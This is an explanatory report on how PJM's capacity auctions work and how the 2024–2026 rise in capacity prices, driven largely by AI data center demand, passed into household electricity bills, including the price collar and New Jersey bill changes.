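# Who pays for grid expansion in PJM: household electricity bills and AI data centers

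## How electricity is paid for in PJM

In much of the eastern United States, homes, factories and data centers draw power from the same plants over the same high-voltage lines, and they share the cost of both. Data centers, the warehouses of computers that run artificial intelligence and other online services, now use so much electricity that the grid needs more plants and lines. This raises the question of whether the companies behind the data centers or everyone connected to the grid should pay for them.

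PJM Interconnection runs the grid where this dispute has gone furthest. It is the country's largest grid operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025), and it covers all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois and south to North Carolina, plus Washington, D.C. More than 67 million people live in this area, according to PJM's *Who We Are*. PJM is named after Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, whose utilities began pooling their power decades ago.

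PJM is a non-profit company with two main jobs. The first is directing the flow of power over the high-voltage lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), PJM's federal regulator, compares this work to air traffic control in *What is PJM and what does it do?*. The second is running the wholesale markets, where power plants sell to the companies that resell electricity to homes and businesses. These suppliers, which PJM's rules call "load-serving entities," may be local utilities or competing retailers.

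PJM owns no power lines or generators. Utilities own the lines, give PJM control of them, and collect regulated rates from those who use them. PJM plans new lines and files a proposal with FERC for who should pay for each one, but the utilities build and own them, as PJM's *Planning for the Future* explains. PJM bills suppliers rather than households, and the suppliers bill their customers.

### The parts of a household bill

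A household pays for five things, and different bodies control the price of each.

| Part | What it pays for | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | The electricity itself | PJM's wholesale markets, under rules FERC approves; then the supplier's contract or the state's process for default supply |
| Capacity | A commitment that enough supply will be there when demand peaks | PJM's capacity auction, under rules FERC approves; then the supplier, as with energy |
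| Transmission | High-voltage, long-distance lines | FERC |
| Distribution | Local wires, substations and meters | The state utility commission, or a city or cooperative board where one of these runs the utility |
| Taxes and surcharges | Government revenue and public programs | Legislatures, local governments and state commissions |

Few bills list all five charges separately. An Ohio bill has three main parts: generation, which includes energy and capacity, transmission, and distribution. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Understanding Your Ohio Electric Bill* puts generation at 48 to 57 percent of the total and transmission and distribution together at about half. Most Maryland customers get a single bill covering all the charges, according to the Maryland Department of Natural Resources' *Retail Electric Billing* (2024). The company that sends the bill may therefore have no say over much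 of what it collects, as CAPS (2024), the association of state consumer advocates in the PJM region, notes in its handbook on transmission charges.

The wholesale part is easier to measure. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, calculates it each month. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) gives an average cost of $116.53 per megawatt-hour for January to July 2026. (A megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, a little more than an average American home uses in a month.) Energy made up $75.47 of this, transmission $19.38 and capacity $19.34. The small remainder paid for grid-balancing services and administration. Capacity cost $8.11 per megawatt-hour in the same months of 2025.

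Capacity averaged about a sixth of wholesale cost, but its share varied considerably from month to month. It was 8 percent in January 2026, when a winter storm drove up the price of energy, and 25 percent in March, when energy was cheap again. Capacity charges are more like a subscription than a metered purchase, so their share rises when energy costs fall. Wholesale costs are only part of retail bills, as PJM (2026) noted when it announced its July 2026 auction results, so if the capacity price doubles, a household's bill rises by a much smaller percentage.

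### Capacity and the reserve margin

Customers pay for capacity as well as energy because some plants the grid needs can't cover their costs from energy sales alone. A 100-megawatt gas turbine, for example, might run only 40 hours a year, on the hottest afternoons and the coldest mornings. If it earns $175 per megawatt-hour above the cost of its fuel, it makes $700,000 a year, but staff, maintenance and loan payments cost the owner $8 million. Without other income, the owner would close the plant, and the grid would run short of power during those 40 hours.

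Capacity payments are meant to fill this gap, which economists call the "missing money" problem. PJM states capacity prices in dollars per megawatt-day, the payment for committing one megawatt for one day. Inside Climate News' *Are You a Customer of PJM?* gives the example of a plant with 100 megawatts of capacity, which earns $20,000 a day at $200 per megawatt-day. That is $7.3 million a year, enough for the imaginary turbine to break even. In return, the owner must deliver power when PJM calls for it or face penalties. Electricity users can also sell capacity by promising to cut their demand.

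PJM buys most capacity in its capacity auction, formally the Base Residual Auction, where every accepted seller in an area receives the same price. Each auction covers one delivery year, the 12 months from 1 June. PJM normally holds the auction about three years ahead, though recent ones have been closer to the delivery year. Smaller follow-up auctions adjust the quantity as the year approaches.

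PJM decides how much capacity it needs by forecasting peak demand and adding a reserve margin, because plants break down and forecasts can be wrong. To set the margin, PJM simulates thousands of combinations of weather, demand and plant failures and finds the level of reserves at which it expects a shortage on no more than one day in ten years. Forecast peak demand plus this margin is called the reliability requirement. For the 2028/2029 delivery year, the target margin was 20 percent above peak demand, but the July 2026 auction secured only 14.4 percent, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Such a shortfall means thinner reserves and more risk, though PJM does not treat it as a forecast of blackouts.

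PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, so a data center can affect what customers pay before it starts operating. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains that most expected data center demand enters the forecast through adjustments that utilities and other suppliers submit and PJM reviews. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 gigawatts by 2030.

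### From the auction to the customer

PJM charges electricity suppliers for capacity. Each supplier pays the capacity price in its zone, the utility area where its customers live, multiplied by the amount of capacity those customers require. PJM passes the money to the power plants. NRG (2025), which sells electricity to retail customers, says the supplier then calculates each customer's share of the cost and adds it to the customer's price.

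That portion depends on the customer's peak share, or "peak load contribution" in PJM's rules. The local utility calculates it, and PJM's *THEO, PLC & NSPL Methodology Inventory* lists each utility's procedure. Under *How PPL Calculates Customer PLCs* (2014), PPL Electric Utilities in eastern Pennsylvania starts with the five highest peaks on the PJM system in the previous summer, excluding weekends and holidays. The customer's average contribution to those peaks sets its capacity charge for 12 months from the following June. At Penn Power, another Pennsylvania utility, the five hours used for one such year all ended at 5 or 6 p.m., on three days in July 2023 and two in September, so electricity used at midnight did not affect the charge.

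For ordinary homes, a utility can fall back on a class-average peak share. FirstEnergy's *Summary of Reconciliation Factors & Default Peak Load Shares* gives about 2.9 kilowatts for Penn Power's standard residential class. Leaving aside some scaling factors, a household with a peak share of 3 kilowatts would owe 90 cents a day, or about $27 a month, at a capacity price of $300 per megawatt-day. Its supplier will usually include this in a price per kilowatt-hour. At the same capacity price, a data center with a peak share of 300 megawatts would owe $90,000 a day, or about $33 million a year.

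Data centers pay the same rate for capacity as households, and the dispute is over how high that rate is. If new data centers push the auction price from $100 to $300, a household's monthly charge rises from $9 to $27 even though it uses no more power than before. PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects, but utilities divide the cost according to the previous summer's peaks. When a data center opens late, existing customers therefore pay for the capacity bought for it, less whatever PJM can sell off in a follow-up auction.

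Some suppliers are not exposed to the auction price because they own power plants, or have long-term contracts with them, and can use the plants' earnings to offset what they owe. PJM therefore cautions that the value of an auction, $16.4 billion for 2028/2029, is not the total cost to customers.

Households that never choose a retailer depend on how their state buys default supply. New Jersey buys it through an auction among suppliers. Lahvis and colleagues found that the resulting contracts protected customers against swings in energy prices but generally offered no long-term protection against capacity prices. That made sense while capacity was plentiful and cheap, but when the price jumped, these customers paid the increase. In *States Can Promote Affordability and Reliability* (2026), PJM urges states to check whether their default arrangements suit a period of high prices.

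### Federal and state powers

Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states keep authority over power plants, local distribution and retail sales. The rates FERC oversees must be "just and reasonable." They also must not discriminate unduly, so customers in similar positions cannot face different charges without a good reason.

States use their authority differently. In some, a single utility owns both the power plants and the wires, and the state commission oversees its investment and sets retail rates to match its costs (PJM, 2026). Other states, including New Jersey and Ohio, opened generation to competition in the late 1990s and now rely on PJM's markets for supply.

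PJM can charge a utility for capacity under rules FERC has approved, but the state commission decides how the utility splits that cost among its customers. If a utility serves 200,000 homes and one very large data center, for example, the commission can put the data center in a rate class of its own. The Statement of Principles, a non-binding document that the White House and 13 governors signed in January 2026, keeps this division of authority. The National Governors Association explained in *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* that PJM would charge suppliers for new plants, and the governors would then have state regulators design rate classes that pass the cost to data centers.

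State authority is also limited. New Jersey's 1999 competition law bars the state's utility board from setting the price of competitive generation, so the board has less control over a data center that buys power from a retailer than over one that takes all its service from the utility.

Courts have also stopped states from intruding on federal authority over wholesale prices. In 2011 New Jersey, worried that PJM's one-year prices would never get plants built, ordered its utilities to sign 15-year, fixed-price contracts for 2,000 megawatts of new capacity. The plants had to sell in PJM's auction. Utility customers would pay the difference if the auction price was below the contract price, and receive it if the auction price was above. A federal appeals court struck the program down in 2014, reasoning that New Jersey was in effect setting a wholesale price, which only FERC may do. In *Hughes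 v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016) the Supreme Court rejected a similar program in Maryland, but left states free to support power plants by means "untethered to a generator's wholesale market participation". How much that allows is still unclear, which matters for any state that wants long-term contracts for new plants.

### Cost causation

Federal and state regulators start from the principle of cost causation, which holds that those who cause a cost, or benefit from it, should pay it. Charging customers by their share of peak demand is one application, since plants that run a few hours a year exist to meet demand in those hours.

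The principle is harder to apply to new demand. At 5 p.m. on a hot July day, a kilowatt for an air conditioner and a kilowatt for a server put the same strain on the grid, and charges based on peak share are the same for both. Servers, however, account for most of what has changed since the grid had spare power plants. Lahvis and colleagues base their view on this change. They call data centers the primary driver of the present risk of shortage and recommend that reforms assign data centers the costs and risks of serving them. The words "or benefit from it" also make it harder to decide who should pay, since a line built for one data center may make a whole region's supply more reliable.

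### How PJM changes its rules

PJM's charges and market rules are on file with FERC, and PJM cannot change them on its own. Two sections of the Federal Power Act set out how they can be changed.

Under section 205, PJM files its own proposed rule change and FERC decides whether the new rule is just and reasonable. The rule need not be the best one available. FERC can accept or reject it, but cannot substitute a substantially different one without PJM's consent. The law requires 60 days' notice unless FERC waives it. PJM (2025) used this route in March 2025 to propose that customers paid to cut their demand be available to do so around the clock. A few weeks earlier, it had filed the price collar, a temporary ceiling and floor on capacity prices. America's Power (2025), a coal industry group, noted in its protest that PJM had asked FERC to shorten the notice period so that the collar could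 take effect on 31 March.

Before PJM files a proposal with FERC, its members usually debate it and vote. Members are divided into five sectors, including plant owners, transmission owners and large users. Each sector has a fifth of the vote, and a proposal needs two-thirds to pass the senior committees. State consumer advocates can vote in the users' sector, but state utility commissions cannot vote. PJM's board makes the final decision on most filings, though according to FERC, members can also send a proposal forward without the board by a two-thirds vote.

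Section 206 is used to challenge a rule already in force. Anyone may file a complaint without a vote or PJM's approval, and FERC may also open a case itself. The test is stricter, because whoever challenges the rule must first show that it is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. Showing that a better rule exists is not enough. FERC sets a replacement only after the existing rule has been shown to fail this test.

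## July 2024 to December 2025: capacity prices rise and are capped

In PJM's July 2024 auction, the price of capacity in most of its area rose about ninefold, from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day. Demand had grown and supply had shrunk, but by much smaller factors. The auction's design can turn a fairly small change in the balance between supply and demand into a very large change in price.

### How the auction sets a price

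Each seller offers an amount of capacity and names the lowest price it would accept. For an existing plant, that price should be roughly what the owner would save by closing it, such as staff and maintenance costs, minus what the owner expects to earn from selling energy. Most existing plants must take part. A few companies own so much of the supply that PJM can rarely meet its target without them, so PJM limits the prices they can ask. It then ranks the offers from lowest price to highest.

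Households and businesses do not bid for capacity, so PJM draws a demand curve for them that sets the price it will pay at each level of supply. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) gives the quantities for the July 2024 auction. PJM would pay the maximum price, which it derived from the cost of building a new gas plant, if supply was 98.9 percent of the reliability requirement or less. At 101.6 percent, the price would be three-quarters of what a new plant would need from capacity payments on top of its energy earnings, and at 106.8 percent it would be zero. The requirement was about 144,000 megawatts, so the price would fall from its maximum to zero over a range of roughly 11,000 megawatts.

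The slope was meant to make prices steadier. PJM's earlier capacity market required a fixed quantity, so a slight surplus could make capacity almost worthless and a slight shortage could push the price to its limit. According to Lahvis and colleagues, FERC accepted the sloping curve in 2006 because it expected steadier prices to make plants cheaper to finance. It also expected owners to gain less by withholding supply.

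PJM sets the price where the stack of offers meets the demand curve, and pays that price to every seller whose offer it accepts. Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity, and the highest offer PJM must accept to get them is $100 per unit. All the sellers receive $100 per unit, and customers pay $10,000. Then a data center needs one more unit, and the only remaining offer is $200. The price for all 101 units rises to $200, and the total is $20,200. The data center pays $200 of this. The original customers pay $20,000, twice as much as before, for the same 100 units. Of the extra $10,200, the owners of existing plants receive $10,000 and the owner of the added plant receives $200.

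Paying each seller only what it asked for would keep the total in the example to no more than $10,200 if offers stayed the same, but sellers would stop asking for just what they need. They would guess the price of the most expensive accepted offer and ask for slightly less, and large companies with good forecasters would guess best. Defenders of the single price add that it rewards owners who cut their costs. Lahvis and colleagues present both positions and note that the single price is hardest on customers when new plants are expensive, as they are now.

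### The July 2024 auction

The auction covered the delivery year starting in June 2025. Prices exceeded $269.92 in two zones where power lines could not bring in enough supply, reaching $466.35 around Baltimore and $444.26 in the zone of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility. The previous record for the main auction was $174.29, for 2010/2011 (Anderson and Hale, 2024). The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, according to PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024).

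Part of the increase in the total came from Dominion's return to the auction for 2025/2026. Dominion had arranged its own capacity outside the auction since 2022/2023, so the earlier $2.2 billion total left out most of what its customers were paying. At the Dominion zone's price, the capacity sold there came to about $3.3 billion of the new $14.7 billion total. The ninefold rise in the price is therefore a better measure of how much capacity costs rose than the nearly sevenfold rise in the total.

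PJM met its reserve target in this auction, securing reserves of 18.5 percent above peak demand against a target of 17.8 percent. In the previous auction, it had secured 20.4 percent against a target of 14.7 percent, so the margin above the target shrank from 5.7 percentage points to 0.7. Only 20.7 megawatts of year-round capacity went unsold. When almost all the supply is sold, the price depends mostly on the height of PJM's demand curve and much less on what the last plant costs to run.

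Manu Asthana, then PJM's chief executive, said the market was "sending a price signal that should incent investment in resources."

### Why the price rose

PJM had raised its forecast of peak demand by 3,243 megawatts since the previous auction, and it expected data centers to account for most of the growth in demand over the following years. It had also raised its target reserve margin by about three percentage points.

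At the same time, PJM began to credit many plants with less capacity. It counts plants at less than full size because they can break down, run out of fuel or depend on the weather. If 100 megawatts of eight-hour batteries prevent as much shortage as 70 megawatts of a plant that never fails, PJM credits the batteries with 70 megawatts. Before July 2024, it rated gas, coal and nuclear plants mainly by how often each broke down. Under the new method, it considers the hours when shortages are most likely and the chance that many plants will fail together, as gas plants did in the 2014 polar vortex and in Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

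The gas capacity on offer fell from about 85,500 to 66,400 megawatts, though most of the plants were still there. That drop exaggerates the effect on the price, because PJM also lowered its capacity requirement to match the new counting method. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) estimates that the new method and related rule changes reduced supply by about 2,600 megawatts.

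Whether customers should have paid for those 2,600 megawatts depends on how gas plants will perform in the next severe winter. The market monitor argues that PJM now prepares for storms earlier and more cautiously, so the failures of 2014 and 2022 may be a poor guide to future performance. PJM replies that it has too little evidence to conclude that mass failures will not recur. E3, a consultancy PJM hired to review the method, found it generally reasonable but suggested improvements. If PJM is right, earlier prices were low partly because they counted capacity that would not have been available in an emergency.

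Retirements physically reduced supply. Measured at plants' full capacity, which the new crediting method doesn't affect, the supply eligible for the auction fell by about 6,500 megawatts in a year, with plants inside PJM accounting for about 5,000 of that. Owners had closed 54,000 megawatts between 2011 and 2023, mostly without trouble, because new gas plants replaced old coal plants and demand was flat. Low capacity prices probably didn't help keep plants open. The market monitor, cited by Lahvis and colleagues, put the annual costs that owners could avoid by closing gas, diesel, solar and wind plants at between $79 and $149 per megawatt-day. At a capacity price of $28.92, owners had to cover most of those costs from the energy market, while a price of $269.92 was well above them.

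PJM also excluded two plants from the supply count even though they were going to keep running. Their owners wanted to close them, but the local grid still needed them, so PJM arranged for customers to pay to keep them open. Customers were then paying for these plants as well as an auction price that PJM had calculated as if the plants did not exist. The market monitor had asked PJM to count them, and PJM did so from the next auction, offering their capacity at $0 and crediting the revenue to the customers who paid for them.

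Finally, few new plants were ready to replace those that had gone. PJM used to study requests to connect to the grid one at a time, in order of arrival, and a surge of requests in the late 2010s overwhelmed the process. Lahvis and colleagues cite research that found new gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to connection agreement. Many projects remained unbuilt even after completing PJM's process. In July 2024 these totaled about 38,000 megawatts, held up by problems that included financing, equipment and local permits, according to T&D World's *PJM Interconnection’s Capacity Auction Secures Resources to Meet RTO Reliability Requirement*.

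PJM did not publish a breakdown of the price increase by cause, and the separate effects cannot be added together. On the demand curve, less than 4,000 megawatts separated the middle point from the maximum price. The higher forecast and the stricter crediting together tightened the market by more than that, even without counting retirements.

### The price collar

On 30 December 2024, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint with FERC under section 206, arguing that the capacity market produced unjust and unreasonable rates. He and PJM agreed on terms within about a month. PJM then filed them as its own proposal under section 205, so Shapiro never had to prove that the existing rules were unlawful. On 21 April 2025, FERC approved a price ceiling of about $325 per megawatt-day and a floor of about $175 for the next two auctions.

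The $325 ceiling was still nearly three times the $116.30 average that Monitoring Analytics reported for auctions before July 2024, but it was lower than the maximum PJM had been planning. The monitor estimated that the agreement would cut annual capacity revenue, which customers pay, by $8.7 billion compared with that plan, assuming a demand forecast 5 percent higher than in July 2024. It recommended that FERC approve the agreement, though it still opposed price floors in principle. The floor offered plant owners some protection if prices collapsed, but prices have not come near it.

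The monitor also objected to how PJM carried out the agreement. PJM kept its old demand curve and cut off the top, so the price would stay at the cap even when supply slightly exceeded the requirement. The monitor wanted a new curve that started to slope down from the cap at 99 percent of the requirement. PJM also set the cap at $256.75 per megawatt of a plant's full size and converted this into a price for credited capacity using the rating of a standard gas turbine. At a rating of 79 percent, the cap is $325. When PJM lowered the rating to 78 percent and then 77 percent, the cap rose to $329.17 and then $333.44, even though the agreement's main attraction was a known maximum price.

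### Two auctions at the cap

The July 2025 auction, for 2026/2027, reached the cap of $329.17 everywhere. Prices rose for most of the region but fell for Baltimore and Dominion. The total cost was $16.1 billion. Forecast demand had risen by another 5,446 megawatts, which outweighed several changes that added to supply. PJM now counted the two plants it was keeping open, and wind, solar and battery owners had to offer their capacity, which had previously been optional.

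PJM's total capacity, including what some utilities arranged for themselves, was only 139 megawatts above its requirement. Under the monitor's version of the curve, that surplus would have been enough to bring the price below the cap.

The December 2025 auction, for 2027/2028, reached the new cap of $333.44, with a total of $16.4 billion. This time PJM fell about 6,500 megawatts short of its requirement, which had grown by about 6,300 megawatts, again largely because of big new users. PJM described this as the first shortfall since the auction began in 2007. The reserve margin was less than 15 percent, against a target of 20 percent.

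The shortfall would have been larger if PJM had not changed how it credited customers who are paid to cut their demand. Once these customers had to be available at all hours, PJM raised the share of their promised cuts that it counted as supply from 69 to 92 percent. This added about 1,800 megawatts of counted supply, even though the customers had promised slightly smaller cuts than the year before.

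### What the cap saved and what it cost

PJM reran both auctions without the collar, using the same offers. For the July 2025 auction, PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) gives a price of $388.57 and an extra cost of $2.9 billion. Customers would have paid more for exactly the same amount of capacity, because PJM had already accepted practically everything on offer.

Without the cap, the price in the December 2025 auction would have been $529.80 in most of the region, and the total cost would have been $9.9 billion higher, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). PJM would also have bought about 800 more megawatts, enough to close about an eighth of the shortfall, because some owners had asked for more than the cap allowed.

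The $9.9 billion would have been a very high price for 800 megawatts of capacity for one year. Lahvis and colleagues cite recent estimates of around $3,000 per kilowatt for a new gas plant. At that cost, a plant large enough to earn 800 megawatts of credit would take about $3 billion to build and would last for decades. Nearly all of the $9.9 billion would have gone to owners who had already agreed to supply capacity for less.

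PJM estimated from the two simulations that the cap saved $12.8 billion over two years. Shapiro's office claims about $18 billion for the same period. PJM's figure is easier to check because it is based on the offers that owners made, but PJM cautions that it does not know what they would have offered without a cap.

The more serious argument against the cap is that it could reduce supply in later years. PJM's inquiry into the shortfall found that capacity was sometimes worth more in neighboring grids than PJM was allowed to pay, which gave owners a reason to sell elsewhere. PJM also warned that the cap could discourage construction of new plants. Price caps are supposed to allow high prices in times of scarcity, because investors need good years to make up for bad ones. If governments step in whenever prices are high, investors will stop counting on good years, a problem PJM has called a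 "credibility trap."

Removing the cap probably would not have been enough to get plants built, though. Brattle, a consultancy PJM hired, estimated what a new gas plant would need from the capacity market for 2028/2029. Its lower estimates ran from below $200 to just over $350 per megawatt-day, and its higher ones from nearly $400 to more than $500. A cap of $325 rules out many of these plants, while a price of $530 would cover most of them if it lasted. But Brattle also estimated that an investor who expects prices to fall again once cheaper plants arrive would need at least $633 in the first year, and possibly as much as $3,040.

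In the first two auctions it covered, the price collar saved customers billions of dollars with little loss of capacity. The case for it weakens the longer it lasts, because developers have more time to respond to prices and more reason to think the cap is permanent. FERC has since extended it for two more delivery years.

### Whether high prices brought new plants

| Auction held | Delivery year | Months ahead | Price per megawatt-day | New and enlarged capacity |
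|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025/2026 | 10 | $269.92 | 864 MW |
| July 2025 | 2026/2027 | 10 | $329.17 | 2,669 MW |
| December 2025 | 2027/2028 | 18 | $333.44 | 774 MW |
| July 2026 | 2028/2029 | 23 | $325.00 | 525 MW |

After the July 2025 auction, PJM (2025) argued that supply was responding to the higher prices. New plants and expansions of existing ones had supplied 2,669 megawatts, the first increase in four auctions. The owners of 17 generating units totaling about 1,100 megawatts had also withdrawn plans to retire them.

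The next two auctions did not support the first part of this argument. New and enlarged capacity fell to 774 megawatts and then to 525, with the price at the cap both times. The total capacity offered grew by 3,447 megawatts in July 2026, but PJM attributed the increase in accepted capacity mainly to higher ratings for existing resources and fewer owners failing to make an offer.

Developers had very little time to respond to prices, so the decline does not prove that they ignore them. PJM had planned to hold the 2025/2026 auction in May 2022, the usual three years ahead, but auctions stopped while FERC considered new market rules (PJM, 2024). PJM has been catching up since. A developer who saw the July 2024 price and wanted to sell in the next auction had a year to prepare an offer and less than two years to start operating. The 2,669 megawatts that arrived in July 2025 must have come largely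 from projects already under way.

PJM's shortfall inquiry makes the same point about December 2025. A new plant due to open by June 2027 had probably applied to connect between 2015 and 2021, when capacity was cheap and few people expected a surge in demand. The prices of 2024 and 2025 came too late to influence that decision, but they do seem to have kept old plants open.

Lahvis and colleagues expect the normal schedule to return with an auction in May 2027, but this would help less than it once did. Large transformers and gas turbines used to take about 18 months to arrive and now take three to four years. Worldwide orders for gas turbines reached 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while manufacturers could build 60 to 70 gigawatts. Even a developer who reacts on the day of the auction may therefore miss a delivery year three years away.

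There is no shortage of proposed projects either. By February 2026, about 57,000 megawatts of projects had finished PJM's studies and had a connection agreement signed or on offer. In April 2026, developers proposed another 220,000 megawatts when PJM opened its reformed application process. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24,000 megawatts of projects that already had signed agreements, more than half of it gas. Permitting caused 29 percent of the construction delays that PJM recorded from 2023 to 2025. Higher capacity prices can cover the cost of more expensive turbines, but they don't remove permitting obstacles such as the need for county approval of a solar farm.

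### New Jersey's investigation

In August 2025, New Jersey's legislature ordered the state's utility regulator to find out whether the capacity market was securing enough supply at the lowest possible cost. In the resulting study, published a year later, Lahvis and colleagues found that the market had done so across the region for most of its history, usually at much lower prices, but could not under present conditions.

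New Jersey's regulator is not neutral, because it opposed the auction when FERC approved it in 2006. It predicted that one-year prices would not get plants built, and it lost an appeal in 2011. For well over a decade this prediction looked wrong because the market kept attracting enough capacity, and no auction missed its target reserve margin by more than a percentage point until December 2025. The investigation acknowledges this, and its diagnosis of the current problem largely matches one that PJM published in May 2026, that a one-year price is not enough to justify a plant that takes five years to build.

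Developers also have to guess whether the demand will appear, because if it doesn't, their new plants will earn a low capacity price. Lahvis and colleagues cite PJM's comparison of forecast and actual demand from big new users in summer 2025. Demand was 14 percent above the forecast in the Chicago area and 12 percent above it in Dominion's zone, but 12 percent below it in one New Jersey zone. In three other zones, the expected demand did not appear at all. In 2010 PJM had warned that New Jersey might face blackouts within two or three years, but the danger passed because demand was lower than forecast. The forecasts had not fully allowed for the recession.

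PJM treats intervention by governors as a threat to the price signals that investors need, but Lahvis and colleagues think the governors may have had a point, since customers were paying high prices that were not getting new plants built. They support keeping the price collar through 2029/2030.

They are less hopeful about changes to the auction itself. Separate summer and winter auctions would credit plants more accurately, and an auction held closer to the delivery year could use a better forecast, but neither would do much to close the gap between supply and demand. They see more promise in adding a limited number of long-term contracts to the existing market, which would give developers a steady income. But these contracts could shift risk from developers to customers at a time when plants cost more than twice what they did in 2022.

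## June 2025 onward: the increase reaches household bills

The price from the July 2024 auction took effect on 1 June 2025, when the delivery year it covered began. Until then, suppliers kept paying the previous auction's much lower price. According to Monitoring Analytics (2025), capacity averaged 5.4 percent of monthly wholesale costs from January to May 2025 and 22.6 percent from June to November.

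Suppliers had more than ten months to build the new capacity price into what they charged. New Jersey's utilities buy default supply, which the state calls Basic Generation Service, in an auction each February, and the results help set household prices for the 12 months from June. Bidders in February 2025 already knew what capacity would cost. The state's utility regulator projected that average bills would rise by 17 to 20 percent and called PJM's capacity auction the main driver (NJBPU, 2025). The regulator could only certify that the results were consistent with market trends. It could not change the price, and the utilities made no profit on it, according to a customer letter from PSE&G (2025), one of the four utilities.

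### What one home pays

The table gives the monthly capacity charge for a home with a peak share of 3 kilowatts, counting a month as 30.4 days.

| Capacity price per megawatt-day | Where and when it applies | Monthly charge |
|---|---|---|
| $28.92 | Most of PJM, 2024/2025 | $2.60 |
| $269.92 | Most of PJM, 2025/2026 | $24.60 |
| $466.35 | Baltimore, 2025/2026 | $42.50 |
| $329.17 | All of PJM, 2026/2027 | $30.00 |
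| $325.00 | All of PJM, 2028/2029 | $29.60 |
| $554.72 | 2028/2029, if there had been no cap | $50.60 |

In most of the region, the July 2024 auction added about $22 a month to the cost of serving this home. The calculation leaves out PJM's scaling factors, the follow-up auctions, taxes, and the supplier's markup for risk and profit. It also assumes that the supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price and charges each home for its peak share. Most suppliers instead spread the cost over every kilowatt-hour, so a home that uses a lot of electricity at night pays more than it would if charged by peak share.

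PJM calculated that the 2026/2027 price would have been $388.57 without the price collar. By the same arithmetic, that would have cost this home another $5.40 a month. For 2028/2029, the difference is $21 a month.

### Why the increase differed from place to place

New Jersey's default electricity supply comes from three-year contracts, and each February auction replaces a third of them. In 2025/2026, two-thirds of the supply still came from contracts signed in 2023 and 2024, so one might expect customers to have paid only a third of the increase at first.

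The older contracts must have become more expensive too. A PSE&G customer using 650 kilowatt-hours a month faced an increase of $26.87, or about 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. To cause this alone, the new contracts would have had to cost over 12 cents more per kilowatt-hour than the contracts they replaced, but their whole price was only 10.7 cents. Lahvis and colleagues likewise found that the older contracts generally did not protect customers from capacity prices.

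Customers of utilities that own power plants had more protection. Suppose a utility's customers need 10,000 megawatts of capacity and its own plants supply 9,000. When the price rises by $241 per megawatt-day, the utility pays PJM an extra $2.41 million a day, but its plants earn an extra $2.17 million. If the state commission credits those earnings to customers, their costs rise by only $241,000 a day. A utility without plants has no such earnings to offset the $2.41 million. However, the first utility's customers also pay to build and maintain its plants, even in years when capacity from the auction is cheap.

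This is why a zone's auction price can be a poor guide to bills there. Prices in the Baltimore and Dominion zones were both well above $400 for 2025/2026, but Dominion owns many power plants and Baltimore's utility owns none. Baltimore's price then fell to $329.17 for 2026/2027. That cut the example home's capacity charge there by $12.50 a month in June 2026, when the charge rose by $5.40 a month in most of the region.

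A utility can also stay out of the auction and arrange all its own capacity, as Dominion did until 2025. Its customers then pay for the plants and contracts it uses, whatever the auction price is.

Retail contracts add another delay. A household that signed a fixed-price contract before July 2024 could usually keep its price until the contract ran out, unless the terms let the retailer pass on higher capacity costs. After the contract ended, any new offer would reflect the new capacity price.

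These differences make regional averages hard to interpret. In May 2025 the environmental group NRDC warned that bills might rise by $20 to $30 a month, which was a good forecast for New Jersey. But a later update to NRDC's *The Real Reason Your Energy Bills Are Increasing in PJM* puts the increase from the July 2024 auction at about 30 percent for customers across the region. That is well above the increase even in New Jersey, and customers whose utilities own power plants should have seen smaller increases.

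### Two Junes in New Jersey

New Jersey's four regulated utilities are Atlantic City Electric, Jersey Central Power & Light (JCP&L), PSE&G and Rockland Electric. The state regulator projected a large increase in their customers' bills for June 2025, then almost no change for June 2026 (NJBPU, 2026). The projections are for an average residential customer using 650 kilowatt-hours a month, before any credits.

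| Utility | Monthly bill before June 2025 | Change in June 2025 | Change in June 2026 | Monthly bill from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic City Electric | $162.60 | +$28.02 (17.2%) | +$0.22 (0.1%) | $201.76 |
| JCP&L | $112.25 | +$22.67 (20.2%) | +$2.23 (1.6%) | $137.47 |
| PSE&G | $155.84 | +$26.87 (17.2%) | −$3.23 (−1.8%) | $180.23 |
| Rockland Electric | $140.16 | +$25.48 (18.2%) | −$1.17 (−0.7%) | $168.93 |

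The June 2025 increases are close to the $22 in the example, which supports the regulator's view that capacity was the main cause. The match is rough because homes that use 650 kilowatt-hours a month don't all have a peak share of 3 kilowatts.

In June 2026 the capacity price rose again, by about $59 per megawatt-day in most of the region, but two of the four bills went down. Other supply costs must have fallen enough to offset the increase. NJBIZ's *Auction prices spike* quotes an earlier PSE&G statement predicting a nearly flat bill for June 2026 if energy and other supply costs stayed about the same.

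NJBPU gave the price collar part of the credit. Without the collar, PSE&G's $3.23 decrease would have been an increase of about $2, based on the example's figures. But bills remained far above their May 2025 levels. "The pain is still there, but at least we're not increasing it," said Brian Lipman, the state's consumer advocate, in WHYY's *New Jersey ratepayers will catch a break on electricity prices*.

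### Relief and elections

The June 2025 increase took effect at the start of the air-conditioning season. New Jersey's Winter Termination Program, which stops utilities from cutting off qualifying customers who fall behind on their bills, runs only from 15 November to 15 March. NJBPU referred struggling customers to this program and to several others that help pay bills or clear debts.

Mikie Sherrill became New Jersey's governor on 20 January 2026 and declared a state of emergency on utility costs that day in her first executive order. She ordered NJBPU to give every residential customer a bill credit, starting no later than July, to offset increases in supply costs in June 2026. Supply costs barely rose that June, so any credit of more than a couple of dollars a month would in effect refund part of the previous year's increase.

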